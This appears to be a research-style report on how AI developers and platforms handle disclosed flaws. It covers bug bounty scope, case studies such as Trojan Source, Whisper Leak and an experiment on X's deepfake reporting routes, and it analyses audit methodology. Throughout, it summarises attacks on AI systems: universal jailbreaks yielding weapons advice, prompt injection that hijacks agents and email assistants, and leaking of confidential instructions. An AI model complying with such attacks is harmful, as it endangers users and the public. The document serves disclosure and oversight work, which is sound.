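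These grades are weak evidence that disclosure is broken, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite them for that claim. Bounties are only one of six indicators in the category, which also covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Google, which pays for no jailbreaks, got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which both pay for some. The evidence the institute collected on each program is more useful than the letter grade.

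Google opened a dedicated bounty for AI products in October 2025. Its managers admitted that the scope of its earlier AI rewards had not always been clear, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new program is open to almost anyone and pays up to $20,000, adjusted for report quality. Google lets researchers decide when to publish but expects advance notice. It promises to respond promptly, without setting a deadline.

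Jailbreaks remain out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that Google also excluded prompt injections, while Longpre and colleagues, who consulted its form in January 2026, found that the form accepted three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defined. The two accounts probably differ because Google judges these attacks by their results, though it may have changed the rules in between. Its highest rewards are for "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI product change a victim's account or data, and a prompt injection is an obvious way to do that. Google directs reports about a model's content to the feedback tools inside the product.

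The institute's account of Meta is inconsistent. In its summary, the institute praises Meta for bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but its evidence table limits the Meta AI bounty to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. Meta's documents support the table. In its 2025 review, Meta invited reports of privacy or security issues in its language models, and on its program page in May 2026 it asked for security bugs and listed Meta AI among the eligible products. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice therefore probably doesn't qualify. Rewards for Meta AI range from $500 to $30,000.

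SpaceXAI's bounty covers ordinary security problems, such as faulty logins and exposed data, and pays up to $20,000. The company explicitly excludes model behavior and AI safety issues from the bounty and tells reporters to email those to a safety address. The institute found that the company usually triages in-scope reports within about a day and resolves the problems within about three weeks.

All three companies already have teams that receive reports from outsiders, sort them and pay for the good ones, but they have chosen not to use those teams for jailbreaks. OpenAI has a similar exclusion in its general *Safety Bug Bounty*, though it runs separate programs for some jailbreaks.

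### Where policy and practice differ

A policy can understate what a company does. Piao and colleagues class Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, as a silent vendor because its policy doesn't mention AI flaws. Yet Cursor has patched such flaws, including one that let an attacker use prompt injection to run arbitrary code through its AI agent. Running code on someone else's computer is a serious security problem by any standard, so the company could accept that report under its ordinary rules. The patch therefore doesn't show that Cursor would welcome a report of a jailbreak.

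Other silent vendors may be similar. Forty-nine of them host their programs on outside platforms. The team found that two such platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, have added categories for AI flaws. A reporter can choose the right category and still not know whether the vendor considers it in scope.

SpaceXAI's practice, by contrast, falls short of its policy. The policy provides a separate route for reporting model problems, and Piao and colleagues classed vendors with such routes as proactive. But Barton-Cooper got only an automatic response when he used it, while the company usually finishes triaging security reports in a day.

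If a vendor's policy doesn't mention AI flaws, an auditor can partly correct for the omission without sending anything, by checking whether the vendor has published security advisories about such flaws, as Cursor has. An unanswered email leaves no public trace, so an auditor can discover an inactive address only by writing to it or finding someone who has.

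## The same flaw reported to many vendors

When one flaw affects many companies' products, a researcher can report it to all of them at about the same time and compare their responses. Each company learns of a real problem in its own product and gets a chance to fix it. The researcher doesn't have to invent a flaw or pretend to be someone else.

Nobody can produce such a flaw on demand. Researchers find one during other work, report it as they would any other, and then describe the responses, often in a few paragraphs near the end of a technical paper. Most of these accounts leave out something an auditor would want, such as when each company replied or which companies refused to act.

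### Trojan Source

The most detailed account concerns ordinary software. In June 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge discovered that invisible formatting characters can make the code a human reviewer sees differ from the code the computer runs. The flaw, which they named Trojan Source, affected almost every major programming language they tested, along with many of the editors and websites where programmers read code.

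Boucher and Anderson, in *Talking Trojan* (2022), call the disclosure a natural experiment because it let them compare firms with nonprofits, and organizations that handled reports themselves with those that outsourced the work. The term is a little generous because, although the organizations all faced the same flaw, they were not sorted into these groups by anything like chance.

Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), describes how he and Anderson wrote a two-page summary of the flaw with suggested defenses and sent it to 13 companies and open-source projects between July 25 and August 4. They told more organizations as they found more affected products. They published on November 1, after a 99-day embargo.

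*Trojan Source*, the technical paper, reports that the two researchers contacted 19 organizations. All 19 confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch. Eleven ran bug bounties, and five of those paid between $525 and $5,000. (The paper lists three further vendors that CERT/CC told, while Boucher's thesis includes CERT/CC's additions in the 19.) Recording only acknowledgments would have made every organization look equally responsive, although fewer than half committed to a patch.

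The responses depended partly on what each product did. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, which host code, changed how they display it. The developers of the programming language Rust added a warning to its compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run. Oracle closed the report about its language Java as "Not a Bug", saying that the Java team doesn't make the tools people use to review code. The Node.js project also declined, pointing out that its programs aren't compiled in advance, so a warning would appear only when a program was already running, and a false alarm would do more damage.

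Oracle's argument has some merit, since either a compiler or a code editor can stop the attack. But as Boucher notes, compiler maintainers and editor maintainers can each use this argument to leave the work to the other. Responses differed even within Microsoft, which patched its editor Visual Studio Code but gave Boucher and Anderson no commitment about its language C#. An auditor who records one result per company would have to decide which response to count as Microsoft's.

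A patch can also be incomplete or unrelated to a private report. GitHub's warning covered characters that reorder text but not letters that look alike. The developers of the Julia language had no advance notice and fixed the flaw after reading about it in public sources.

#### Firms and nonprofits

Commercial firms were more likely than nonprofit projects to pay a bounty, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 19 organizations. With so few organizations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.76, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. Some relationship is likely, because volunteer projects rarely have money for bounties.

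Payment is also a poor guide to whether a flaw gets fixed. Boucher found the open-source Rust team eager to fix the flaw and among the most helpful he dealt with, whereas Oracle, a large firm, refused to fix it. The main difficulty with open-source projects was reaching them privately. GCC, a widely used C compiler, advertised no way to send a confidential report. Boucher found that companies such as Red Hat, which employ many contributors to these projects, could prepare patches for them before publication.

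#### In-house and outsourced reporting

Seven of the 19 organizations received reports through an outside platform such as HackerOne. These platforms often replied within a few hours, but their staff quickly closed many reports as harmless. An engineer told Boucher that the platforms follow a scope set by each client, and Boucher concluded that they recognize familiar bugs much better than new kinds. Asking for a review by the client's own employees usually worked, and those employees typically judged the flaw relevant.

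In-house systems weren't reliably better. Several companies that used them stalled or ignored the report until Boucher and Anderson contacted someone they already knew there. Organizations that used an outside platform were also more likely to run a bounty (a correlation of 0.65), so with 19 cases it is hard to say whether outsourcing or the bounty's rules caused the hasty rejections. Outside platforms sent the fastest first replies, so a study that measured only that speed would have ranked them highest.

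#### What got vendors' attention

Boucher and Anderson asked MITRE, the organization that sponsors the CVE program, for two CVE numbers in October and received them the same day. MITRE didn't appear to check whether the flaw was a real vulnerability, yet recipients paid noticeably more attention once the reports included the numbers. Reports that named specific products at risk worked best.

Tailoring each report to its recipient should get more products fixed, but it makes the disclosure less useful as an audit because the companies are no longer answering the same message. A researcher could send every company an identical first report, record the replies for a fixed period, and only then start tailoring reports and following up. Boucher and Anderson didn't separate these two phases, so the nine patches they were promised reflect their own persistence as well as the vendors' habits.

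Answering questions about the first 13 reports became a full-time job for several weeks. Telling many organizations also made the technique harder to keep secret, and two recipients experimented with it in public before the embargo ended.

### Bad Characters

Trojan Source grew out of Bad Characters, an earlier discovery that similar hidden or lookalike characters can cause errors in software that processes human language, such as translation services and hate speech filters. Boucher and his colleagues reported the attack to the companies whose models it had worked on. More than two years later, almost nothing had changed, except that Google seemed to have made its translation service resistant to two variants of the attack but not to a third.

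Boucher offers several explanations. Retraining a large model takes time and money, and data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than the programmers who build operating systems. Security teams and machine-learning teams may each expect the other to deal with the problem. The press also covered Trojan Source much more heavily.

All of these are plausible, but the two disclosures differed in effort as well as in the type of software. For Trojan Source, the researchers used official channels, obtained CVE numbers, brought in a coordinator and announced a publication date. For Bad Characters, they only notified contacts at the companies, because they assumed that bounty programs wouldn't accept machine-learning flaws. This weaker effort may explain some of the neglect. To find out how much, someone would have to report a machine-learning flaw with the same effort that went into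 Trojan Source.

The researchers said in *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post on their laboratory's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that they hoped others would publish the mechanics of individual disclosures. Several teams have since done so for AI products, though in much less detail.

### Jailbreaks reported to AI developers

In *Dark LLMs* (May 2025), Fire, Elbazis and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel described reporting a universal jailbreak to several leading AI providers. They had started from a method that someone posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier, and their version got past the safeguards of nearly all the models they tested. They wrote to the providers directly and through bounty programs. Several companies never answered, and others replied that jailbreaks were outside their bounties' scope and suggested a different channel.

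Ben-Gurion University's *Proceed with Caution*, an article for the public, gives a slightly different account, in which one major company failed to respond and others dismissed the jailbreak as non-critical. The two accounts are compatible if the other silent companies were small, but neither names a company or gives a date. Fire and colleagues also don't say whether they tried the channels that the companies suggested. Being sent to a different inbox is inconvenient, but it isn't a refusal, and a report sent there might have got a better response.

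The jailbreak's age may be more informative than the developers' replies. A developer that watches public forums could have found the original post on its own. The jailbreak still worked on many leading models seven months later, which suggests that their developers had missed it, given it low priority or been unable to block it.

#### The same company, different flaws

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak only to xAI, so his case can't show whether other developers would have treated him better. Comparing it with a security flaw xAI had heard about a few months earlier can still reveal something about the company.

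That flaw, described in *Whisper Leak* (2025), let someone watching a user's encrypted internet traffic guess what the user was discussing with a chatbot. The researchers began notifying 28 AI providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never responded despite repeated reminders. Although xAI dealt with this privacy flaw within about two months, it later sent only an automatic response to Barton-Cooper's evidence of chemical weapons advice.

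The type of flaw is the obvious explanation for the different responses, particularly as xAI excludes model behavior from its bounty, but the sender may also have mattered. Microsoft's security response center helped notify vendors about Whisper Leak, and a company may well answer Microsoft before it answers one researcher writing to a general safety address.

Google also handles the two kinds of flaw differently. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reported a flaw in AI agents to Google, which replied on April 22, 2026 that it had filed a bug with the responsible product team and would share the outcome. Google directs reports about a model's content to the feedback tools in the product.

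Besides the thumbs-down button, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found a form for legal complaints. It asks users to explain why the content is unlawful in their country and warns that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Someone reporting a universal jailbreak through the form would have to present it as one illegal answer, with no place to describe the method. The test shows that these tools are badly suited to serious reports, but not whether Google's staff act on the complaints they receive. An auditor could examine that only by submitting a distinctive flaw through the button and retesting the model over the following weeks.

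### Security flaws in AI products

Disclosures of security flaws have covered many more vendors than jailbreak disclosures have. The largest, in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), concerned prompt injection against AI assistants that read and send email. The researchers contacted 67 vendors, of which four make frameworks for building such assistants and 63 make finished applications. All four framework makers acknowledged the flaws, but only 18 of the 63 application makers (29%) did. If the two groups had been equally likely to acknowledge them, all four framework makers would have been among the 22 vendors that did so only about 1% of the time.

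Framework makers probably have more experience receiving vulnerability reports, since other programmers build on their code. But their answers didn't lead to quick fixes. The disclosure produced 16 CVE numbers, and the vulnerabilities they identify were all still open when the researchers published. The researchers withheld the numbers so that attackers couldn't use them to find unpatched systems.

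Vendors also acknowledged a flaw without fixing it in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), a study of ways to make AI applications reveal their developers' confidential instructions. All six platforms that received reports acknowledged them. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem as medium severity and gave the researchers some recognition through their bounties. Yet the researchers found no standard or effective remedy in use.

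Some vendors, like Oracle before them, answered that the problem was someone else's responsibility. The *Agentic Botnets* flaw arises when an AI agent trusts content from a code repository that an attacker controls. GitHub, which hosts repositories, replied in February 2026 that nobody had bypassed any of its controls and that letting people create repositories under available names was "expected behavior". GitHub was right that the agent makes the mistake, but it was also one of the few organizations that could protect users of every agent at once.

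An auditor needs to know how long fixes take in ordinary software to judge whether AI companies are slow. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days for a fix. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how AI systems find software vulnerabilities, concludes that the time from report to fix has not noticeably changed even though AI now finds many more bugs. By the 120-day standard, the two to four months that four companies took to address Whisper Leak were unremarkable. *SoK* also suggests that how a vulnerability is reported to the code's owner affects whether it gets fixed. Owners had fixed 82 of the 87 vulnerabilities reported by Big Sleep, Google's bug-hunting AI, by October 2026, while most of those reported in bulk remained unfixed. An auditor who sends a developer hundreds of jailbreaks at once may learn more about how many reports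 it can handle than about its willingness to fix them.

### Known and unknown reporters

Boucher and Anderson sometimes made progress only after reaching someone they knew at the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they too have had to contact staff personally to draw attention to their findings. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts.

Gleave's experience is a useful upper bound on what connections can achieve. He leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers before release, and he knows people at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide by themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding. Both are campaigning for an independent body to take over some of these decisions, which could lead them to exaggerate,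 but Gleave also has a reason not to, since he has a working relationship with these companies to protect. The two don't say how many findings FAR.AI has reported or how many the developers fixed.

In May 2026, a researcher named Green told AI providers about a weakness in how they protect their models' hidden reasoning. Green said the providers did not acknowledge that it had security implications. Another team later reported the same weakness, along with ways of exploiting it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the team's paper, reports that all the model providers acknowledged receipt and that the team later found its attacks no longer worked.

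That does not prove that a team gets better treatment than an individual, because the team also supplied fuller evidence, including early results from scans of public datasets, where the weakness exposed secrets. The team also wrote after Green, so the providers had had some time to work on the problem. To isolate the effect of reputation, an auditor would have to send the same evidence under different names, which would no longer be an ordinary disclosure.

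### The responses side by side

The table collects these cases. Blank cells mark points on which the published accounts give no answer.

| Flaw | Reported | Told | Acknowledged | Fixed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Source (programming tools) | From July 2021 | 19 organizations | All 19 | 9 promised a patch | Many by the end of the 99-day embargo |
| Bad Characters (language software) | About 2021 | Makers of the affected models | | Google, in part | |
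| Universal jailbreak, Ben-Gurion team | By May 2025 | Several providers, unnamed | Some | | |
| Whisper Leak (privacy of chats) | From June 2025 | 28 providers | | OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, Microsoft | About 2 to 4 months |
| Prompt injection in email assistants | 2025 | 67 vendors | 22 | None of the flaws with CVE numbers, at publication | |
| Universal jailbreak, Barton-Cooper | October 2025 | xAI | Automatic response only | | |
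| AI agents trusting attackers' repositories | By early 2026 | Google, Cline, Cursor, GitHub | Google, GitHub | GitHub declined; Google was still deciding in April | |
| Leaks of applications' instructions | By mid-2026 | 6 platforms | All 6 | No effective remedy | |
| Hidden reasoning, Green's report | May 2026 | AI providers | Not as a security problem | | |
| Hidden reasoning, later team | By August 2026 | Model providers, Microsoft, Hugging Face | All model providers | Attacks stopped working | |

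The last two columns are blank for both jailbreaks. The researchers described the replies but did not report whether any developer fixed the flaw. They could have checked this by retesting the models.

### Why the comparisons can mislead

A flaw shared by several products can be much more serious in some than in others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer whose model mostly resists a reported jailbreak can reasonably give the report lower priority, but to an outsider this would look the same as neglect. An auditor should therefore measure how much the flaw affects each product before reporting it, and compare only companies whose products it affects about equally.

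Those results also show how hard it is to credit a fix to a report. Expert testers found ten universal jailbreaks for biological topics in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the four other subject areas, they found at least as many in the newer model as in the older one. Outsiders can't tell whether a report prompted the improvement in biology.

Vendors also influence one another. During the Trojan Source embargo, many of the recipients shared a private message board run by CERT/CC, where they could discuss defenses. That probably helped them fix the flaw, but it violates the assumption behind the correlations that the 19 decisions were independent. A company may also decline to act because a competitor has declined, or hurry because one is about to publish a patch.

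Published accounts may overstate how often developers ignore reports, because people who are ignored may be more likely to write about it. Suppose that developers ignore half of all jailbreak reports, and that 40% of the people they ignore publish an account, compared with 10% of the people they answer. Then 80% of the published accounts would describe being ignored. This bias could apply to Barton-Cooper's story, though that doesn't make the story less true. It affects disclosures to many vendors less, because researchers with a paper to publish will usually publish it whether or not any one company replies.

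Those papers can mislead in the opposite direction, however, because of which companies they name. *Whisper Leak* names four companies that fixed the flaw but none that refused or stayed silent, and Fire and colleagues name none at all. A tally of named companies across such papers will therefore tend to overstate how often companies fix flaws, while a collection of individual complaints will overstate how often they stay silent. Researchers could avoid this by deciding, before sending the first report, to name every recipient, and by telling the recipients so.

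Some people who find jailbreaks don't report them. *ADVERSA* (2026) got past the safeguards of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but told none of the three, reasoning that the general approach was already widely known. The Ben-Gurion team, by contrast, reported a method that had been public for seven months. If most researchers don't report widely known methods, developers will hear mainly about new techniques and much less about old ones that still work, even though unskilled attackers are most likely to find the old ones.

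## A test of two reporting routes at X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing yet to a randomized experiment on a channel for reporting AI-generated harm. The team, led by Li Qiwei of the University of Michigan, posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented women on X (formerly Twitter). They reported half as copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity, then tracked which ones X removed over 21 days. The reports went to X as the host of the images, not to the developer of the model that made them, so the results apply only indirectly to AI labs.

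X's rules banned intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, and said that whoever first posted one should be immediately and permanently suspended. But in 2024, no federal law required X to act on a report of such an image. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act did require platforms to remove copyrighted material promptly after a valid notice. A victim can use that law only if she owns the copyright, usually because she took the picture herself.

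### Images, accounts and reports

The team generated five pictures, each of a different white woman who looked to be in her mid-20s to mid-30s, nude from the waist up with her face visible. Using only young white women kept race and age from affecting the comparison, but it means the study can't show how X treats other victims.

The team posted the pictures from ten new X accounts, all created within three days and made as alike as possible. Each account had a random first name followed by digits, had no profile photo, and followed 10 to 15 accounts drawn at random from a list of popular ones about sports, cooking, photography and pets. Each posted all five pictures once, at random times over two days, with the same pornographic hashtags.

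Five more accounts, one for each invented woman, sent the reports. The team reported every post from five of the posting accounts as nudity and every post from the other five as copyright infringement. It filed a separate form for each post, hoping that different reviewers or separate runs of software would handle them. Both groups of accounts posted the same five pictures, so the pictures can't explain a difference between the routes. In a pretest, reporting one copy of a picture didn't lead X to remove other copies, even those posted by the same account, so a removal through one route was unlikely to affect the copies reported through the other.

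Li and colleagues describe random names and posting times, but they do not say whether they assigned accounts to the two routes at random. The accounts were so similar that the method of assignment probably made little difference.

### Results

| | Copyright | Non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posting accounts | 5 | 5 |
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Days from posting to report | 17–19 | 10–12 |
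| Posts removed | 25 | 0 |
| Average hours to removal | 20.3 | |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5, temporarily | 0 |

X removed every picture the team reported for copyright, the fastest in about 13 hours and all within 25. It removed none of the pictures the team reported as nudity.

X also emailed the five suspended accounts a full copy of the copyright complaint. In a real case, that email would give the victim's name and street address to the person who had posted her picture. The accounts in the nudity group received no penalty and no message, although X's policy called for permanent suspension.

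### Counting accounts instead of images

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this extreme if the route made no difference. X could remove 25 of the 50 posts in about 126 trillion ways, and only two of them put all the removals under one reporting route. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

That calculation treats the 50 posts as independent. But the team assigned whole accounts to a route, and X may well treat the five posts from one account alike, particularly if it judges the account as well as the post. Treating each account as one observation leaves ten. There are 252 ways to choose five accounts from ten, and two of them would give a result as extreme as the actual one, so p is 2/252, or about 0.008.

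This is still good evidence that the two routes worked differently, but much weaker evidence of how big the difference is. If the 25 posts in the nudity group were independent, a 95% confidence interval for X's removal rate would run from 0 to 14%. If only the five accounts were independent, it would run from 0 to 52%, so the study can't rule out that X would have acted against as many as half of such accounts.

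Even the accounts may not have been independent. X removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, although they were on five different accounts. The average time to removal ranged from 13.3 hours for one woman's pictures to 24.2 hours for another's. X seems to have grouped the reports by sender or by picture, despite the separate forms. If it grouped the nudity reports the same way, it made only about five decisions on each route, in five matched pairs. Copyright did better in all five pairs. If the route made no difference, the same route would do better in all five pairs one time in 16, which gives a p-value of about 0.06.

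A p-value doesn't account for a fault that affects every report sent through one route. The team sent each set of reports within about two days, and it sent the copyright set a week after the nudity set. If X's system had lost the nudity reports that week, all 25 would have failed. The team could have guarded against this by repeating the test a few months later, but not by posting more pictures.

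### Whether the law made the difference

Li attributes the result to the law, telling the university's news service that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies" (Hindi, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, 2026). This is plausible because a platform that ignores valid copyright notices risks liability for the infringement, whereas in 2024 federal law largely shielded X from liability for intimate images its users posted.

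But the reports also differed in length and detail. The nudity report was three short sentences. The copyright report was much longer, linked to the original picture and included a statement under penalty of perjury. When the team tried a brief copyright message in a pretest, X didn't remove the picture and asked for more information, so results under the same law depended on what the report contained. The team didn't try a longer, more detailed nudity report.

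A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues don't say whether or how they met X's ID requirement for women who didn't exist. They list an official ID among the things X required for a nudity report but not for a copyright report. If X discarded reports that lacked a valid ID, the 25 failures would show that it had a strict requirement for filing, and perhaps that it didn't tell people when they had failed to meet it, but not that it ignored complete reports from real victims.

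Nudity reports are also harder to judge. X allows consensual nudity, so a reviewer has to decide whether the woman in the picture agreed to its publication. A copyright reviewer can compare the post with the original or accept the sworn statement. X appears to have accepted the statements, since it removed 25 pictures and suspended five accounts at the request of people who didn't exist. The perfect removal rate is therefore also evidence that the copyright route is easy to abuse.

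Another possible explanation is that software processed the copyright forms while the nudity reports waited for a person. The delays of 13 to 25 hours fit a program that runs on a schedule about as well as they fit an employee working through a queue. Automation and legal duty are compatible explanations, because a company may automate a route when the law penalizes delay.

Real victims' experiences give some support to the nudity result. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), Li and several members of the same team interviewed 13 people who had reported intimate images of themselves to online platforms, and found the reporting processes hostile, opaque and ineffective. The interviewees were real people, so invented identities can't explain their difficulties. But 13 interviews can't establish how often X ignores a report.

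A better test of Li's explanation would keep the nudity route and change the law behind it. Congress has since done roughly that.

### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025, and its rules for platforms took effect a year later. Covered platforms must let people request the removal of real or AI-generated intimate images shared without their consent. Platforms must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, which X did not do in the 2024 pretest. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these rules. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026), penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

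X has added a separate reporting route for the Act. On its *US Take It Down Act* page, X promises to remove reported images within 48 hours and to tell the reporter the outcome. People in the United States can file a report without an X account.

So far, outsiders have mostly tested whether platforms have a reporting form. Indicator checked 16 platforms three times between May 12 and May 19, 2026, for *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. By the law's deadline, it had found some way to report such images on every platform except Apple's App Store. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examined the reporting screens of seven platforms, including X, and found the systems onerous and unclear. Neither study timed removals, and nobody appears to have published a test that times them under the new law.

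Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that the Act doesn't require transparency reports, so platforms' own figures may not fill the gap. The FTC collects complaints about platforms that miss the deadline. Those complaints can reveal failures, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of valid requests platforms received.

It is also unclear how strictly the government will enforce the Act. On May 20 the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies but made no formal finding, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, might face few consequences even if they don't comply. If she is right, slow removals at X would be stronger evidence of weak enforcement than of legal duties failing in general.

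Li's team could not simply repeat its experiment. A valid request must concern an "identifiable individual", according to the National Law Review, and must state a good-faith belief that that person didn't consent. X could probably ignore a request about an invented woman without breaking the law, and a volunteer would have to claim falsely that she hadn't agreed to the picture. Researchers could instead follow requests from real victims, with their permission, and record how long each one took. They would give up control over the pictures and the choice of route, but X would have a legal duty to act on the requests.

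Such a study should also look for wrongful removals, because if it measured only speed, a platform that removed everything would score best. Pfefferkorn expects the short deadline, large fines and legal immunity for good-faith mistakes to make platforms "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries that they will remove lawful material, such as sex workers' consensual pictures.

### Safeguards and objections

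Li and colleagues took several precautions in the original study. They searched for each face with Google, Yandex and PimEyes, a facial recognition service, to check that it didn't match a real person. They posted from new accounts with few followers. They chose X over Reddit, where volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures. Their 25 copyright reports added about 0.017% to the more than 150,000 that X received in a year.

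The university's ethics board classed the study as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects. This didn't settle whether the study might harm anyone, since X's moderators may have had to view the pictures and other users could see them. Li and colleagues say the classification shows the limits of relying on ethics boards.

They also acknowledge that developers often train deepfake models on pictures of people who never agreed to it, and that a generated face can match a real person by accident. Searching for the faces reduced only the second risk. The pornographic hashtags seem to conflict with the aim of limiting the audience, although the 50 posts received only about 411 views in total.

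The strongest objection is that each copyright report stated, under penalty of perjury, that a fictional sender with a randomly generated address had authority to act for the copyright owner. Li and colleagues compare this to an earlier case in which federal courts ruled for researchers who wanted to use fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. The comparison offers only limited support, because fake profiles usually break a website's terms of use, whereas a false sworn notice may break a federal law. The team had made the pictures, so it could perhaps argue that the real owner had approved the reports, but it would have been safer to have a real team member sign them.

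### Reports to a model's developer

Removing an image made by Grok, xAI's chatbot, doesn't fix the model that made it. Users can ask Grok in a public thread on X to edit someone's photo, and Grok posts the result there. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image. It estimated that about 3% resulted in a sexualized picture of a real person without that person's consent.

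A victim can now demand that X remove such a picture within 48 hours. But X's duty covers only the picture and its known copies, so X can comply while Grok keeps producing similar ones. Someone who wants the model changed has to report a flaw to its developer, through the kind of safety address that sent Barton-Cooper only an automatic response. Harlan and colleagues find it unclear what the Act requires of AI companies that build such tools but don't consider themselves hosts of users' content. The FTC has interpreted the Act broadly in at least one area, by sending warning letters that treat "nudify" websites as covered platforms.

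The X audit's method would also work at an AI developer, although measuring repairs would be harder. X could remove one copy of a picture and leave another up. All users of a hosted model generally share the same safeguards, so blocking a jailbreak reported through a web form will probably also block the same jailbreak reported by email. An auditor could still compare replies to the two reports. To compare repairs, she would need to randomly assign different jailbreaks of similar severity to the two routes.

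An auditor should also expect a developer to group related reports, as X seems to have done. If one researcher sends 20 jailbreaks by web form and another sends 20 by email, the developer's staff may open one case for each sender. She would then have two observations instead of 40, and could not tell the effect of the route from the effect of the sender.

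## Jailbreak reporting programs at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading AI developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both pay for universal jailbreaks through bug bounties, mainly for those that get a model to help with biological weapons. People in these programs should have the best chance of a proper response, since the company has vetted them, told them what to look for and offered them money. If a company neglected even these reporters, a stranger writing to a general inbox could expect very little, but treating invited experts well wouldn't show that the company also treats strangers well.

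### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI (2025) opened its first biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI has since repeated the bounty for newer models, with changes to the test.

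| Model | Opened | What one prompt must do | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Answer ten questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Answer ten questions without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Answer five questions without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Defeat a preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

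OpenAI (2025) added the moderation rule when it extended the bounty to GPT-5. The rule makes the test harder because a prompt that gets every answer but sets off an automatic check no longer wins. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) then halved the number of questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an app for the company's coding agent.

These changes make it hard to compare results from year to year. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, and the questions are independent, it would pass a ten-question test about 11% of the time and a five-question test about 33% of the time. Real questions aren't independent, since a prompt that works on one probably works on similar ones, but the shorter test is still easier if the questions are equally hard. The number of winners could therefore rise even if the safeguards hadn't changed.

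The early bounties ran for limited periods. In March 2026 OpenAI told researchers to apply to its private programs for particular harms "when they arise", which did little to help those who found a biological jailbreak between programs. OpenAI closed this gap on July 9 by making the bounty permanent and accepting applications at any time. It also doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.5 was out of scope after July 27, so a universal jailbreak that worked only on that model would no longer qualify.

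Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI also invites people from its own list of trusted testers. Everyone accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). For GPT-5.5, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The restriction on communications matters most to an auditor, because it prevents participants from saying when OpenAI replied, what grade it gave or whether it promised a fix, even if they leave out every detail of the jailbreak.

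OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement how many people had taken part in the GPT-5.5 bounty or whether anyone had won. The total payout would also have been a poor measure of how many jailbreaks were found, because OpenAI had promised the full reward only to the first person to clear all five questions. If six people had each found a different universal jailbreak, OpenAI could have paid one of them $25,000 and given the rest smaller awards or nothing.

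### OpenAI's public bounties

Anyone can apply to the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026. It covers hijacked AI agents, leaks of the company's confidential information and ways around account restrictions, but not jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak will often fail the second condition, since a developer may have to retrain a model or a safety filter to block it. OpenAI used much the same argument to exclude model safety problems from its first bounty in 2023, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

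The reporter Tom Quinn puts the program's maximum reward at $7,500, but actual payments seem to have been much smaller. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the program had rewarded six vulnerabilities and that its average payout over the previous three months was $250. This was also the minimum payout, so every reward in those months must have been about $250.

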